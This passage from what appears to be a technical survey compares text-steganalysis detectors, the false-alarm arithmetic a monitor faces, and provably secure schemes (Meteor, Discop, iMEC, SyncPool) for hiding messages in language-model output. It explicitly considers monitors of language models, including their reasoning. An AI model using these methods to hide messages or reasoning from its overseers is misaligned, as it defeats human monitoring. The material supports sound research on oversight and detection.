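Compared with arithmetic coding, the general detector's accuracy on film reviews was about two percentage points lower for grouping, five lower for Huffman coding and nine lower for Discop. Its accuracy did not fall on a second collection of film reviews, but it did on news. There it scored between 7 and 13 points lower than Llama detectors trained on news, which had scored between 87.6% and 90.0%. It also flagged more innocent texts, 12% for news compared with 5% for film reviews. According to the researchers'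 analysis, sentences that look suspicious among film reviews can be normal among tweets.

The detector generally performed better on a new code than on a new kind of writing. One would expect this if it mainly detects GPT-2's text, because GPT-2 still generates the text under a new code, whereas a new kind of writing changes what the human text looks like.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested detection when the monitor does not know which of two codes an encoder uses, by mixing stego texts made with arithmetic coding and with grouping. Accuracy fell to 70.7% on tweets, 74.8% on film reviews and 80.1% on news, four to ten points lower than with a single code. The reason for such a large drop is unclear, since both codes follow GPT-2's probabilities fairly closely and the Llama detector transferred between them with little loss of accuracy.

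Researchers have studied changes in payload less. Yang, Wei and colleagues trained a separate detector for each embedding rate, so their results don't show how well a detector trained on large payloads would work on small ones. They also used their network to estimate the rate from a mixture of poems. Its F-value was between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with at most 0.57 for older methods. A monitor could use such an estimate to decide which texts to examine more closely, although the estimate has the same problem with fixed and varied choices as the detector.

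The most important gap is that none of these experiments tested a detector on text from a model that was absent from its training data. A monitor will often face such text, because new models appear all the time. Anwar and colleagues point out that odd-looking text can be a harmless side effect of training. A detector that has learned the patterns in one model's text could mistake another model's patterns for a hidden message.

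Researchers have proposed several remedies, which Wang, Tang and colleagues review:

- *Domain adaptation* addresses a change of source. The detector trains on labelled texts from one source and also adjusts to the new one, so that it relies on features that behave alike in both. A method by Xue's group adds a special layer to the network for this and trains it with three separate objectives.
- *Meta-learning* is for monitors with few examples of a new encoder. The detector practises on many small detection tasks until it can learn another from a handful of texts.
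- *Lifelong learning* presents hiding methods in the order in which they appeared and tries to keep the detector from forgetting the old ones as it learns the new.

The review describes each method's purpose but does not compare their accuracy, and its tables cover only conventional tests. None of these methods removes the human-versus-machine confound. If the labelled examples pair human covers with machine-written stego texts, a detector that adapts well may only become better at recognising machine writing in new settings.

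Some detectors designed for social networks use information from outside the text. One framework combines a network that processes each post with a graph network that models its context, such as the connections between users and posts. Another uses the author's profile. Like pooled steganalysis, these methods can help when a single post is too short to judge. *STLC-KG* is also presented as a detector for social media, but it was tested on film reviews and news articles as well as tweets, and it classified each text separately.

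### What the field tests on

Most of the research uses the same three collections of text. Of the 60 detectors that Yan and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 46 used a collection of 1.6 million tweets from 2009, 43 used IMDB film reviews from 2011, and 31 used American news articles gathered in 2017. All three collections are older than the language models that people now use to write. None contains chatbot conversations, computer code or a model's written reasoning, which a monitor of language models would have to inspect.

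Detectors have also been slower than encoders to adopt large language models. Most methods that hide messages by generating text can run on one, but only five of the 60 detectors can use one. These are the Llama detector, the ChatGPT study, *STLC-KG*, a 2025 detector by Tang's group that can either write out its verdict or act as an ordinary classifier, and a 2026 detector by Barlow that combines several kinds of features. Four involve training with LoRA, and only the ChatGPT study relies on examples in the prompt. BERT remains the most common starting point for detectors.

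This delay also affects claims about encoders. The five detectors that researchers most often use to show that a new encoder is safe, including TS-RNN, all date from 2019 or 2020. A newer detector may still catch texts from an encoder that escapes them. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the older detectors scored 60% to 75% on texts that the trained Llama model classified with close to 90% accuracy.

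Yan and colleagues list the lack of a common benchmark among the field's open problems. Papers differ in the data, prompts, language models, detectors and measures they use, and the survey collects the published results without repeating the experiments. Shared collections standardise only the human-written texts. Each group generates its own stego texts, so two papers that both report accuracy on IMDB may have tested their detectors on the output of different models, with different payloads and lists of candidate words. A monitor therefore cannot tell which detector is better from a score of 97% in one paper and 85% in the other.

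## How often do detectors flag innocent text?

Researchers usually test text detectors on equal numbers of stego and cover texts. A monitor who reads public posts or email will see far more cover texts, perhaps thousands for every stego text. Any of those cover texts can trigger a false alarm, so a detector with a good test score can still produce a list of suspects who are nearly all innocent.

### From error rates to false alarms

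Precision, the share of flagged texts that are stego texts, follows from three numbers. Let b be the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Of all the texts inspected, a share b · t are stego texts that the detector flags, and a share (1 − b) · f are cover texts that it flags. Therefore

precision = b · t / (b · t + (1 − b) · f).

Suppose 100 of a million texts are stego texts, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 texts, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%, so a flagged text is almost certainly innocent, even though it is 89 times as likely as the average text to carry a payload.

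Reducing false positives improves precision much more than catching more stego texts does. Even if the detector caught all 100 stego texts at the same false positive rate, its precision would be only 1.0%. The table gives the precision, at three base rates, of a detector that catches 90% of stego texts.

| False positive rate | 1 stego text in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
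| 1% | 48% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 99.99% | 99% | 47% |

If stego texts are ten times rarer, the false positive rate must be about ten times lower to keep the same precision. Nobody knows the base rate, because successful stego texts go unnoticed, so a monitor has to set a threshold without knowing which column applies.

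Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins, concluding that false alarms are the limiting factor and that the software would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000, which may be unattainable.

Base rates also affect a monitor who knows the model, prompt and code and can add up the evidence token by token. If one text in 10,000 hides a message, the odds start at 9,999 to 1 in favour of innocence, and the monitor needs 13.3 bits of evidence to make them even. A text with 10 bits of evidence is still about ten times as likely to be innocent as to hide a message. In the four-token example with the Huffman code, it takes about 200 tokens on average to reach 13.3 bits, compared with 150 to reach 10 bits.

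### Why balanced tests hide the problem

Three hypothetical detectors with the same 94.5% accuracy on a balanced test can differ a thousandfold in how many false alarms they raise. The F1 score in the table is the F-value that many papers report alongside accuracy. The last three columns apply to a million texts, 100 of which are stego texts.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | F1, balanced test | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
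|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 94.7% | 99 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 94.2% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 89% | 0.01% | 94.2% | 89 | 100 | 47% |

The detector with the highest F1 score is the worst choice for this monitor. If the test set contained stego texts in realistic proportions, the F1 score of the detector in the middle row would drop from 94.2% to 1.8%. Its accuracy would rise to 99.0%, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

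The AUC can mislead in a similar way. In *ROC Curves for Steganalysts*, Westfeld simulated two detectors that both flag 5% of innocent files when they catch half of the stego files. The first detector's scores follow a bell curve. The second's usually vary less but occasionally take extreme values, even for innocent files. The second has the higher AUC, 0.90 versus 0.88. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches 25.5% of stego files and the second only 1.3%, because its threshold has to be high enough to exclude nearly all of the extreme scores from innocent files.

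Westfeld also found that small test sets give imprecise results at low false positive rates. With 1,000 files of each kind, the first detector's true positive rate at 1% false positives ranged from 18% to 33% in 95% of the simulations. Only about ten of the 1,000 cover files determine the threshold at that false positive rate.

### The figures that exist for text

It is hard to say how many papers on text steganalysis report false positives. In their survey of 60 detectors, Yan and colleagues tabulate the models and datasets but not whether each paper gives a false positive rate. They define accuracy, precision, recall (another name for the true positive rate) and F1 as measures of detection, but not the false positive rate, the ROC curve or the share of stego texts caught at a fixed low false positive rate.

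Some false positive rates can still be worked out. On a balanced test set, accuracy A and the F1 score together determine both error rates:

t = F1 · (1 − A) / (1 − F1), and f = t − (2A − 1).

*Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* reports an accuracy of 96.43% and an F1 score of 96.45% for film reviews with a Huffman code at one bit per word. The test had 3,000 texts of each kind, so the detector must have flagged about 97% of the stego reviews and 4% of the innocent ones. This calculation only works for fairly high false-positive rates, because rounding in the published scores hides much smaller ones.

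The next table compares this result with three others. The last column shows the precision each detector would have if one text in 10,000 were a stego text.

| Detector and test | False positive rate | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang, Guo and colleagues, single sentences from books | about 16% | 79.5% | 0.05% |
| *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, film reviews | about 4% | about 97% | 0.24% |
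| Bai and colleagues, film reviews from Discop | 5% | 76% | 0.15% |
| Dimgba and Williams, rank encoding | 1.0% | 49% | 0.5% |

These false positive rates are much lower than the 61.4% of the first synonym detector in 2006, but a monitor who acted on any of these detectors' results would still accuse at least 190 innocent people for every guilty one. Only Dimgba and Williams set a threshold specifically to keep false positives low.

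### Tests in which stego texts are rare

*Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* presented its detector in 2021 as the first solution for settings with more cover texts than stego texts. It used the surplus cover texts for the detector's initial training on ordinary writing. Increasing the number of cover texts in that stage from 6,300 to 18,000 raised the average accuracy of one version from 94.7% to 95.4% on film reviews and from 90.2% to 91.2% on tweets. However, the labelled texts used for training and testing still contained equal numbers of cover and stego texts, so the experiment doesn't show how the detector performs when nearly everything it inspects is innocent.

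*UP4LS* (2023) describes a detector for social networks that takes each user's habits into account. The training data contained 50 to 500 cover texts for each stego text, and existing detectors got notably worse as that ratio rose. The test sets again contained equal numbers of cover and stego texts, so the results show how well detectors learn from few stego examples rather than how often they raise false alarms among many innocent posts.

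Scarce stego texts are a problem because training minimises the average penalty for mistakes. If 99% of the examples are cover texts, a network can achieve a low average penalty while missing most stego texts. *FADRW* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty to counteract this. Training starts with equal weights so that the network first learns general features, then gives more weight to mistakes on stego texts in later stages. By the paper's formula, with 10,000 cover texts and 100 stego texts, a mistake on a stego text would count about ten times as much as one on a cover text. The method also adjusts the network's scores during training so that it has to separate stego texts from cover texts by a wider margin.

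They tested this on conversations from Reddit, X and the Chinese platform Weibo, with stego texts making up less than 1% of the training data. The detector analyzes each post together with the replies around it. The table gives F1 scores for the stego class, first with the standard penalty and then with the new one.

| Platform | Arithmetic coding, 0.24 bits per word | Arithmetic coding, 3.27 bits per word | Grouping, 4.13 bits per word |
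|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 89.6% → 90.0% | 68.5% → 73.5% | 3.5% → 12.4% |
| X | 64.3% → 73.5% | 58.7% → 63.7% | 1.0% → 15.7% |
| Weibo | 73.9% → 77.3% | 20.9% → 35.2% | 4.7% → 22.7% |

The new penalty helped in every case shown, but scores against grouping remained very low. As with RNN-Stega, posts with the smallest payload were the easiest to recognise. This suggests that the detector again responds to the predictable style of such text as well as to the payload.

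Liu and colleagues chose F1 because it reflects performance on the rare class better than accuracy does, but an F1 score doesn't determine the number of false alarms. They report the share of stego texts only for the training data, where it was 1%. If the share was the same in the test data, an F1 score of 90% could mean that the detector caught 82% of stego posts with no false alarms, or that it caught all of them and flagged 0.22% of innocent posts. At a base rate of one stego post in 10,000, precision would be 100% in the first case and 4% in the second.

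### One false alarm in a million: evidence from images

Researchers who study hidden messages in images have set a target of at most one false positive in a million, with the rate known precisely. No one has tried to meet a target nearly that strict for text. The image results show what happens to an ordinary detector when it is allowed very few false alarms, but they can't predict error rates for text, because images contain far more data and have different statistics.

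In *Towards dependable steganalysis*, Pevný and Ker (2015) selected images with known cameras and the same compression setting from a release of 100 million Flickr photos. They used 449,395 cover images and as many stego images for training and validation, and 4,062,128 cover images and 407,417 stego images for testing. The test images came from 43,026 users. Each stego image carried a very large payload.

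The standard detector for images was an *ensemble*, a set of simple classifiers that each examine a random selection of measurements and then vote. Pevný and Ker's version had 300 classifiers with 100 measurements each. Normally, each classifier uses the threshold that minimises the average of the two error rates, and the majority decides. Pevný and Ker instead gave every classifier the same false positive rate and set the number of votes needed for a flag so that the ensemble would catch about half of the stego images. In a further version, they also trained the classifiers with a penalty that grows exponentially as a cover image's score rises towards and beyond the average stego score. This concentrates the training on the few innocent images most likely to cause false alarms.

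| Detector | Stego images missed | False positive rate | False alarms in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifiers and thresholds | 0.13% | 1 in 110 | about 36,800 |
| Standard classifiers, new thresholds | 45.8% | 1 in 3,100 | about 1,320 |
| New penalty and thresholds | 51.2% | 1 in 18,000 | about 226 |

With one stego image in 10,000, these changes would raise precision from 1.1% to 47%. Much of the improvement comes from allowing the detector to miss more stego images, since the standard detector hardly ever missed one. The new penalty cut false alarms by a further factor of six, with only slightly more misses.

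The exponential penalty worked only as part of an ensemble. When Pevný and Ker used it to train a single classifier on all 22,510 measurements, the classifier fitted the peculiarities of the training images. At the threshold that caught half of the stego images, it flagged about one in 1,000 new cover images, compared with one in 4,000 for the standard method. Any collection has few unusual innocent images to learn from, and they are a poor guide to those in another collection.

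The best version's false positive rate, one in 18,000, was still 56 times the target of one in a million, and Pevný and Ker described the hiding method it detected as "lousy". Instagram users upload 95 million photos on an average day, according to *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels*. A detector checking all of them would raise about 5,300 false alarms a day at one in 18,000, and 95 at one in a million.

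Another approach looks only for traces that no innocent image can contain. *Finding Incompatible Blocks for Reliable JPEG Steganalysis* (2024) describes a search for small blocks of pixels that JPEG compression could not have produced. One such block proves that someone modified the image, so the method raises no false alarms. However, it takes a lot of computing time and misses many changes. In one example, the chance of recognising a block is 3% after one modification and 15% after three, so an image with one block of each kind has an 18% chance of detection. No comparable proof exists for text, because a person can write almost any sequence of words.

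### How much innocent text it takes to certify a rate

A monitor who promises a certain false positive rate needs enough innocent texts to check it. Suppose the true rate is p and the detector raises no false alarm on n independent cover texts. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. It falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the monitor can conclude with 95% confidence that

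p is at most about 3/n.

To certify that a detector flags at most one innocent text in a million, testers must run it on three million innocent texts without a false alarm. If there is one false alarm, they need about 4.7 million texts. Measuring the rate, rather than setting an upper limit on it, takes far more. For a margin of error of 20% either way, testers need about 100 false alarms, which at a rate of one in a million means running the detector on about 100 million innocent texts.

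The usual tests are far too small. Even with no false alarms, the 3,000 innocent reviews in the 2021 test could only have shown that the false-alarm rate was no higher than one in 1,000. Dimgba and Williams had one false alarm among 104 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%. Even whole collections would not be enough. By the sizes that Yan and colleagues give, the lowest limit that could be shown is one in 17,000 with the film reviews (50,000), one in 530,000 with the tweets (1.6 million) and one in 900,000 with the news articles (up to 2.7 million). These limits also assume no false alarms, and none of the texts could be used to train the detector or choose its threshold.

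The texts must also be free of hidden messages. If one post in 10,000 were a stego text, three million posts from a live platform would include about 300, and any that a detector caught would be wrongly counted as false alarms. Old collections such as the tweets from 2009 can't contain messages hidden by modern language models, but people write differently now, and many write with the help of a chatbot.

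Very low false positive rates are more practical to calculate than to measure by counting mistakes. Levecque, Klein and colleagues point out in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)* that testing a rate of one in a billion would take more than 10 billion images. They restricted their detector to JPEG images saved at the highest quality setting, where the rounding errors left by compression follow nearly the same distribution whatever camera or software produced the image. The detector measures how far an image's rounding errors depart from that distribution and calculates how often an innocent image would depart as much. It runs a separate test for each of the 64 positions in a block of pixels and allows each test 1/64 of the overall false positive limit, which keeps the combined rate within that limit.

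The equivalent for text is the likelihood ratio computed by a monitor who knows the model, prompt and code. If the detector flags only texts with at least 20 bits of evidence, we can calculate that its false positive rate is below one in a million without testing any texts. In the four-token example with the Huffman code, a stego text reaches 20 bits after about 300 tokens on average. Monitors who can rerun the model have other ways to limit false alarms, which involve checking the computation as well as the text.

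### What makes a certified rate fail

The 3/n rule applies only to texts from the same source as the test texts. *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets* (2017) gives an extreme example from images. A trained classifier wrongly flagged 17 of 125 innocent images from one collection, but 117 of 125 from an unfamiliar one. A method that makes its own training examples from the images under inspection wrongly flagged fewer of the unfamiliar images (57) but more from the first collection (39). For text, the Llama detector of Bai and colleagues flagged 5% of human film reviews and 12% of human news sentences, so a false-alarm rate measured on reviews would have understated the rate on news by more than half.

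Another problem is that correlated texts make a test set look larger than it is. Suppose the three million innocent texts come from 3,000 people who each wrote 1,000. If false alarms depend mainly on personal style, the test set is effectively a sample of only 3,000 styles. Zero false alarms would then show only that fewer than about one writer in 1,000 has a style that triggers the detector, and such a writer could be flagged repeatedly. Splitting news articles into sentences to get a larger test set causes the same problem.

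Statisticians often approximate the equivalent number of independent texts by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1) · r, where m is the number of texts per writer and r is the correlation between false alarms on two texts by the same writer. With 1,000 texts per writer and a correlation of only 0.01, three million texts are equivalent to about 273,000 independent ones. The certified limit on the false-alarm rate then rises from one in a million to about one in 91,000.

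Levecque and colleagues calculated a limit on their detector's false alarm rate. The limit held on a million artificial images with independent pixels but not on real photos, perhaps because neighbouring pixels in a smooth area such as a clear sky resemble each other. To fix this, they discarded smooth blocks and replaced the theoretical distribution with one measured from about 100 cover images. The detector then stayed within limits below one in 10,000 in a test on 70,000 cover images, but it gave no verdict on 3% of them. It also caught far fewer stego images than an existing method at low false positive rates. Words in a text also depend on each other, so a detector that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence in the same way.

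### When a second check can rescue a noisy detector

A precision of 0.9% is too low to justify accusing someone, but it can be good enough for deciding which texts to examine more closely. Out of a million texts, the detector flags 10,089, including 90 of the 100 stego texts. If a second check of those flagged texts also catches 90% of the stego texts and flags 1% of the others, 81 stego texts and about 100 innocent ones remain, which raises precision to 45%.

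This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Two neural detectors that both respond to machine-written style will tend to flag the same innocent texts. If the second flagged half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 innocent texts would remain and precision would be 1.6%. Human reviewers would make different mistakes, but they may not be able to detect hidden messages by reading alone, since Wilson's judges could not distinguish CoverTweet's messages from ordinary tweets. At five minutes per text, they would also need more than 800 hours to review all the flagged texts. A useful review needs new evidence, such as a larger sample of the sender's writing.

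*The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* proposes a two-stage design for images that uses such evidence. An algorithm with few false positives first finds suspicious channels, and another with few misses then searches them for stego images. The second algorithm can tolerate more false positives because stego images are not rare in those channels. If a fifth of the texts in a suspicious channel carried a payload, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 96%. But if the first stage has picked an innocent sender, the second can seem to confirm the mistake, because the same detector would still flag about ten of every 1,000 innocent texts from that sender.

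## Can a hidden message be impossible to detect?

Every detector described so far relies on some difference between cover texts and stego texts. Cachin called a scheme *perfectly secure* if the KL divergence D between their distributions is zero, which means there is no difference to detect, and *ε-secure* if D is at most a small number ε. An ε-secure scheme may leave a trace, but D limits how well any possible detector can use it.

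### A limit on every detector

However complicated a detector is, it ends with a yes or a no. If its false positive rate is f and its true positive rate is t, the KL divergence between its answers on cover texts and its answers on stego texts is

d = f · log₂(f / t) + (1 − f) · log₂((1 − f) / (1 − t)).

By Cachin's bound, d can't exceed D. To see why, divide all texts into those that the detector flags and those that it passes. The total divergence then splits into three parts:

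D = d + f · D(flagged) + (1 − f) · D(passed).

D(flagged) is the divergence between flagged cover texts and flagged stego texts, and D(passed) is the divergence between passed cover texts and passed stego texts. Neither can be negative, so d is at most D. The detector's yes or no therefore carries no more information about a text's source than the text itself does, and may carry less.

In the soup example, D was 0.105 bits for a single word. Suppose a detector flags a text when the word is "cold" or "salty". It flags 40% of covers and 50% of stego texts, so d is only 0.029 bits. The detector loses the rest because it treats the two words alike, although only "salty" is more common in stego texts. A detector that flags only "salty" keeps all 0.105 bits.

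Now suppose D is 0.1 bits for everything the monitor can read from a sender, and the monitor tolerates a false positive rate of 1%. If the detector caught 10% of stego texts, d would be

0.01 · log₂(0.01 / 0.10) + 0.99 · log₂(0.99 / 0.90) ≈ −0.033 + 0.136 = 0.103 bits,

which is just over the limit. The highest possible true positive rate is 9.8%. At a base rate of one stego text in 10,000, only about one flagged text in 1,000 would be a stego text.

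The table gives the limit for other values of D. The last column shows how soon the Huffman code in the four-token example reaches each value.

| Total divergence | Highest possible true positive rate at 1% false positives | Length of text with the Huffman code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 2.7% | less than 1 token |
| 0.1 bits | 9.8% | 2 tokens |
| 1 bit | 53% | 19 tokens |
| 10 bits | 99.9% | 191 tokens |

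These are upper limits, and a real detector may do much worse. They also depend on the total divergence, not the divergence per token. Cachin's definition of security for long sequences required only that the divergence per symbol approach zero as the sequence grows. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, object that the total can still grow without limit. If the divergence per token is 1/√n bits for a text of n tokens, a text of 10,000 tokens has a divergence of 0.01 bits per token but 100 bits in total, enough for near-certain detection. Wang and Moulin therefore call a scheme "perfectly secure" only if its complete stego texts have exactly the same distribution as cover texts.

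Undetectable schemes exist even for covers whose distribution nobody knows. Wang and Moulin describe one of Cachin's, in which the encoder searches a collection of innocent texts for one that a hash function maps to the payload. The stego text is then a genuine cover text. The search is the difficulty, because the encoder must try about 2^k texts on average to hide k random bits. That is about 1,000 texts for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40.

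### A monitor with limited computing power

Cachin's bound holds even for a monitor with unlimited computing power, which makes perfect security hard to achieve with a short key. If the encoder encrypts a long English message with a 128-bit key, such a monitor could try every key and check whether any produces readable English. A monitor testing a billion keys per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

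Ruling out even that search requires a key that grows with the message. Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues (2015) present such a scheme in *A One-time Stegosystem and Applications to Efficient Covert Communication*, keeping the key as short as possible relative to the message. For longer messages, they stretch the key with a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that turns a short key into a long string of bits that looks random. The scheme is then secure only against monitors who can't tell these bits from truly random ones.

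*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) built this restriction into the definition of security. In its version of the prisoners' problem, the monitor may sample as many innocent texts as time allows. The monitor then chooses messages and submits them to a machine, which either hides them or ignores them and returns innocent texts of the same length. The monitor has to decide which kind of machine it is. The monitor's *advantage* is the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A scheme is secure if every monitor with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows. With an advantage of one in a billion, a detector that flags 1% of cover texts flags at most 1.0000001% of stego texts.

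Hopper and colleagues proved that a simple scheme meets this definition. The encoder samples a possible next piece of text, applies a keyed function that returns 0 or 1, and samples again if the result is not the bit it needs. They show how to turn any monitor that could detect the scheme into a program that distinguishes the keyed function from a truly random one just as well and in nearly the same time. So no such monitor can exist if the keyed function is secure.

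They showed that secure schemes for hiding messages exist if and only if *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, although most of modern cryptography relies on them.

The proof also requires that no possible next piece of text have a probability of 50% or more, a condition that "hot" violates in the soup example. And the encoder must have a perfect source of innocent text that can produce several independent continuations of the same conversation. Hopper and colleagues call this source the weakest point of their schemes. A person who writes two versions of a letter will remember the first while writing the second, and a real monitor could exploit the connection between them.

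### How an encoder can keep a model's probabilities

Language models supply the source of text that Hopper and colleagues had to assume. *Leveraging Generative Models for Covert Messaging* (2021) describes the common approach, which treats a model as a collection of probability distributions, one for each context. To write normally, a program can divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens, as arithmetic coding does, giving each a part as long as its probability. It then picks a random number and writes the token whose part contains it. To hide a message, an encoder can replace the random number with one that depends on the message. As long as that number looks random to anyone without the key, the tokens appear with their usual frequencies.

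*Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) masks the next bits of the payload with fresh pseudorandom bits and uses the result as the number that selects the next token. Each token is assigned a range of numbers, and the receiver recovers the leading bits that all numbers in the range share. The mask has to change at every token. Suppose 90% of the numbers in a token's range begin with 0, so the receiver can't be sure of even the first bit. If the encoder used the same number again for the next token, that number would begin with 0 in 90% of cases instead of 50%, and a monitor could eventually notice. With fresh masks, anyone who can distinguish Meteor's text from the model's normal output can also break the pseudorandom generator.

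Another approach uses a *coupling*, a table that links two distributions without changing either. According to Yan and colleagues, the 2023 work on a method called iMEC showed that a scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it corresponds to a coupling of encrypted messages and cover texts. The table below couples one random payload bit with the word after "The soup was".

| Payload bit | hot | cold | salty | Total |
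|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |

For a 0, the encoder always writes "hot". For a 1, it writes "hot" 20% of the time, "cold" 60% and "salty" 20%. The bottom row matches the model exactly, so the message can't be detected from word frequencies. A receiver who sees "cold" or "salty" knows that the bit is 1, while "hot" makes 0 five times as likely as 1. On average, one word provides 0.61 bits about the payload, and the receiver can use later words to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Many tables have the right totals, and the method looks for one with *minimum entropy*, in which the word gives as much information as possible about the payload.

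*Discop*, by Ding, Chen and colleagues, is the scheme whose film reviews the Llama detector flagged. It achieves the same result with random numbers that the sender and receiver share. It makes several copies of the model's distribution and shifts the stretches along the line by a different amount in each. The payload determines which copy the encoder uses. Shifting a stretch does not change its length, so every token keeps its probability in every copy. The receiver knows the random number and checks which copy would have produced the token. If several would have, the token carries less of the payload or none.

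Ding and colleagues also explain why earlier schemes were not exact. Adaptive dynamic grouping needs groups of equal total probability, but real distributions can almost never be split evenly. The best split in the soup example puts "hot" in one group (60%) and the other two words in the other (40%). The encoder then writes "hot" half the time instead of 60% of the time, which leaves a divergence of 0.029 bits.

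Yan and colleagues compare the main schemes as follows. N is the number of candidate tokens, and B is the number of payload bits that a scheme processes as a block.

| Scheme | Keeps the model's distribution exactly? | Computing work per token grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive dynamic grouping (2021) | No | N · log N |
| Meteor (2021) | No | N |
| iMEC (2023) | Yes | 2^B · N |
| Discop (2023) | Yes | N |
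| SparSamp (2025) | Yes | 2^B |
| Range coding (2026) | Yes | N |

An encoder can now be exact without losing much speed or payload. SparSamp and the range-coding scheme both use nearly all of the available randomness to carry the payload. Another scheme from 2025 hides the payload in the choice among several candidate outputs, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities and works with a hosted model.

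A "yes" in the table assumes that the payload, or the random number that the encoder and the receiver share, is truly random. In practice both usually come from a short key, so the guarantee holds only against monitors who can't break the encryption, which is the kind of guarantee Hopper and colleagues defined.

### Undetectable compared with what?

The proofs compare stego text with the same model's normal output. Kaptchuk and colleagues state that their text is indistinguishable from normal model output but not from real communication.

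The Llama detector flagged 76% of Discop's film reviews and 5% of human ones. By Cachin's bound, these rates imply a divergence of at least about 1.7 bits between human reviews and Discop's, allowing for sampling error. The divergence between Discop's reviews and GPT-2's own can still be zero.

The guarantee is most useful where readers expect model output, as a monitor who inspects a chatbot's answers does. In 2021 Kaptchuk and colleagues could already point to news articles and art that people had made with generative models. But to use one of these schemes, the encoder must control how the program draws tokens from the model, or at least which of several outputs it sends.

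Even then, the innocent output must come from the same model with the same settings. One such setting is *temperature*, which makes likely tokens likelier when it is below 1. Suppose innocent users leave it at 1 and an encoder uses 0.8. In the four-token example, the probabilities change from 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% to about 55%, 29%, 12% and 3%. A monitor who knows both settings gains an average of 0.014 bits of evidence per token and needs about 720 tokens for 10 bits. This evidence comes from the setting, not the payload, so an innocent user who chose 0.8 would look just as suspicious.

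A proof about a scheme also doesn't rule out mistakes in the program that runs it. Ding and colleagues examined published code for arithmetic coding and Meteor. Before drawing each token, the code removed unlikely tokens, rescaled and rounded the remaining probabilities, and adjusted the list again. The researchers found that these steps severely distorted the model's distribution. A monitor who knows the program can look for such distortions even if the scheme is sound.

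Yan and colleagues make the related criticism that the field's security evaluations are unrealistic, because researchers measure divergence only from a language model and most papers don't ask people whether the generated text looks natural. The proofs also cover only the words, but a monitor may have other evidence, such as when the messages were sent.

### When the receiver's calculation does not match

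With most of these schemes, the receiver has to repeat the encoder's calculation with the same key, model, settings, prompt and preceding text. If any of these differ, the receiver may be unable to recover the message, but the text is no easier for the monitor to detect, because it still follows the model's distribution. Detection becomes easier only if the encoder changes the text to prevent such errors.

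The best-known error is *tokenization mismatch*. The encoder produces tokens, but the receiver gets only text and has to split it into tokens again. If the encoder produced "notebook" as "note" and "book" but the receiver's program treats it as a single token, the two sides will calculate different probabilities from that point on.

The simplest remedy, from 2022, is to remove tokens that could cause confusion from the list of candidates. The receiver then always recovers the message, but the encoder never writes some tokens that the model would. Suppose the removed tokens have a total probability of 1% at each step. Only about one in 1,000 innocent texts of 690 tokens would contain none of them, so their absence gives the monitor 10 bits of evidence. If even one of them appears, this encoder can't have written the text.

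A 2025 method called SyncPool avoids leaving this trace. It groups all tokens that could be confused with each other into a pool. The payload determines the pool, and shared random numbers determine the token within it. This keeps the distribution exact and the message free of errors, but the choice within a pool carries no payload. Yan and colleagues report that the capacity falls to zero when SyncPool uses the model's entire vocabulary, probably because very short tokens, such as single letters, begin so many others that everything ends up in one pool. ReTokSync, from 2026, intervenes only when confusion occurs. It also keeps the distribution exact, but some errors remain. No method yet keeps the distribution exact and the message free of errors while requiring little computation.

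The sender's and receiver's computers can also calculate different probabilities. Yan and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which hosted language models gave different next-token probabilities for the same prompt. A small difference moves the borders between tokens, which can make the receiver read the wrong bits. Error-correcting codes can correct some of these errors, but they reduce the payload.

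A more practical problem is that the receiver needs the encoder's prompt to reproduce the model's probabilities. If the prompt is always the same, the texts can't adapt to new topics or conversations, but if it changes, the encoder has to tell the receiver, and a monitor might discover that second line of communication. One scheme from 2025 avoids much of this by giving only the encoder access to the model, so the receiver doesn't have to reproduce its probabilities.

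### Text that leaves too little choice

A token can't carry any of the hidden message if the model predicts it with certainty. Kaptchuk and colleagues give the example of an encyclopedia sentence in which "Rex" is almost inevitable after "Tyrannosaurus". They found that the uncertainty in GPT-2's predictions varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes fell close to zero.

An older scheme, like that of Hopper and colleagues, samples again until the text matches the next bit of the message. When Kaptchuk and colleagues used it with GPT-2 to hide a 16-byte message, it failed every time. Skipping the most predictable tokens cut the failure rate to between 0% and 10%, but the encoder then chose some tokens noticeably too often. Collecting several tokens before hiding each bit kept the text secure but made it very long. It averaged 503 tokens with the weakest setting they tried and 2,995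 with the strongest, at which point the text was 871 times as long as the message.

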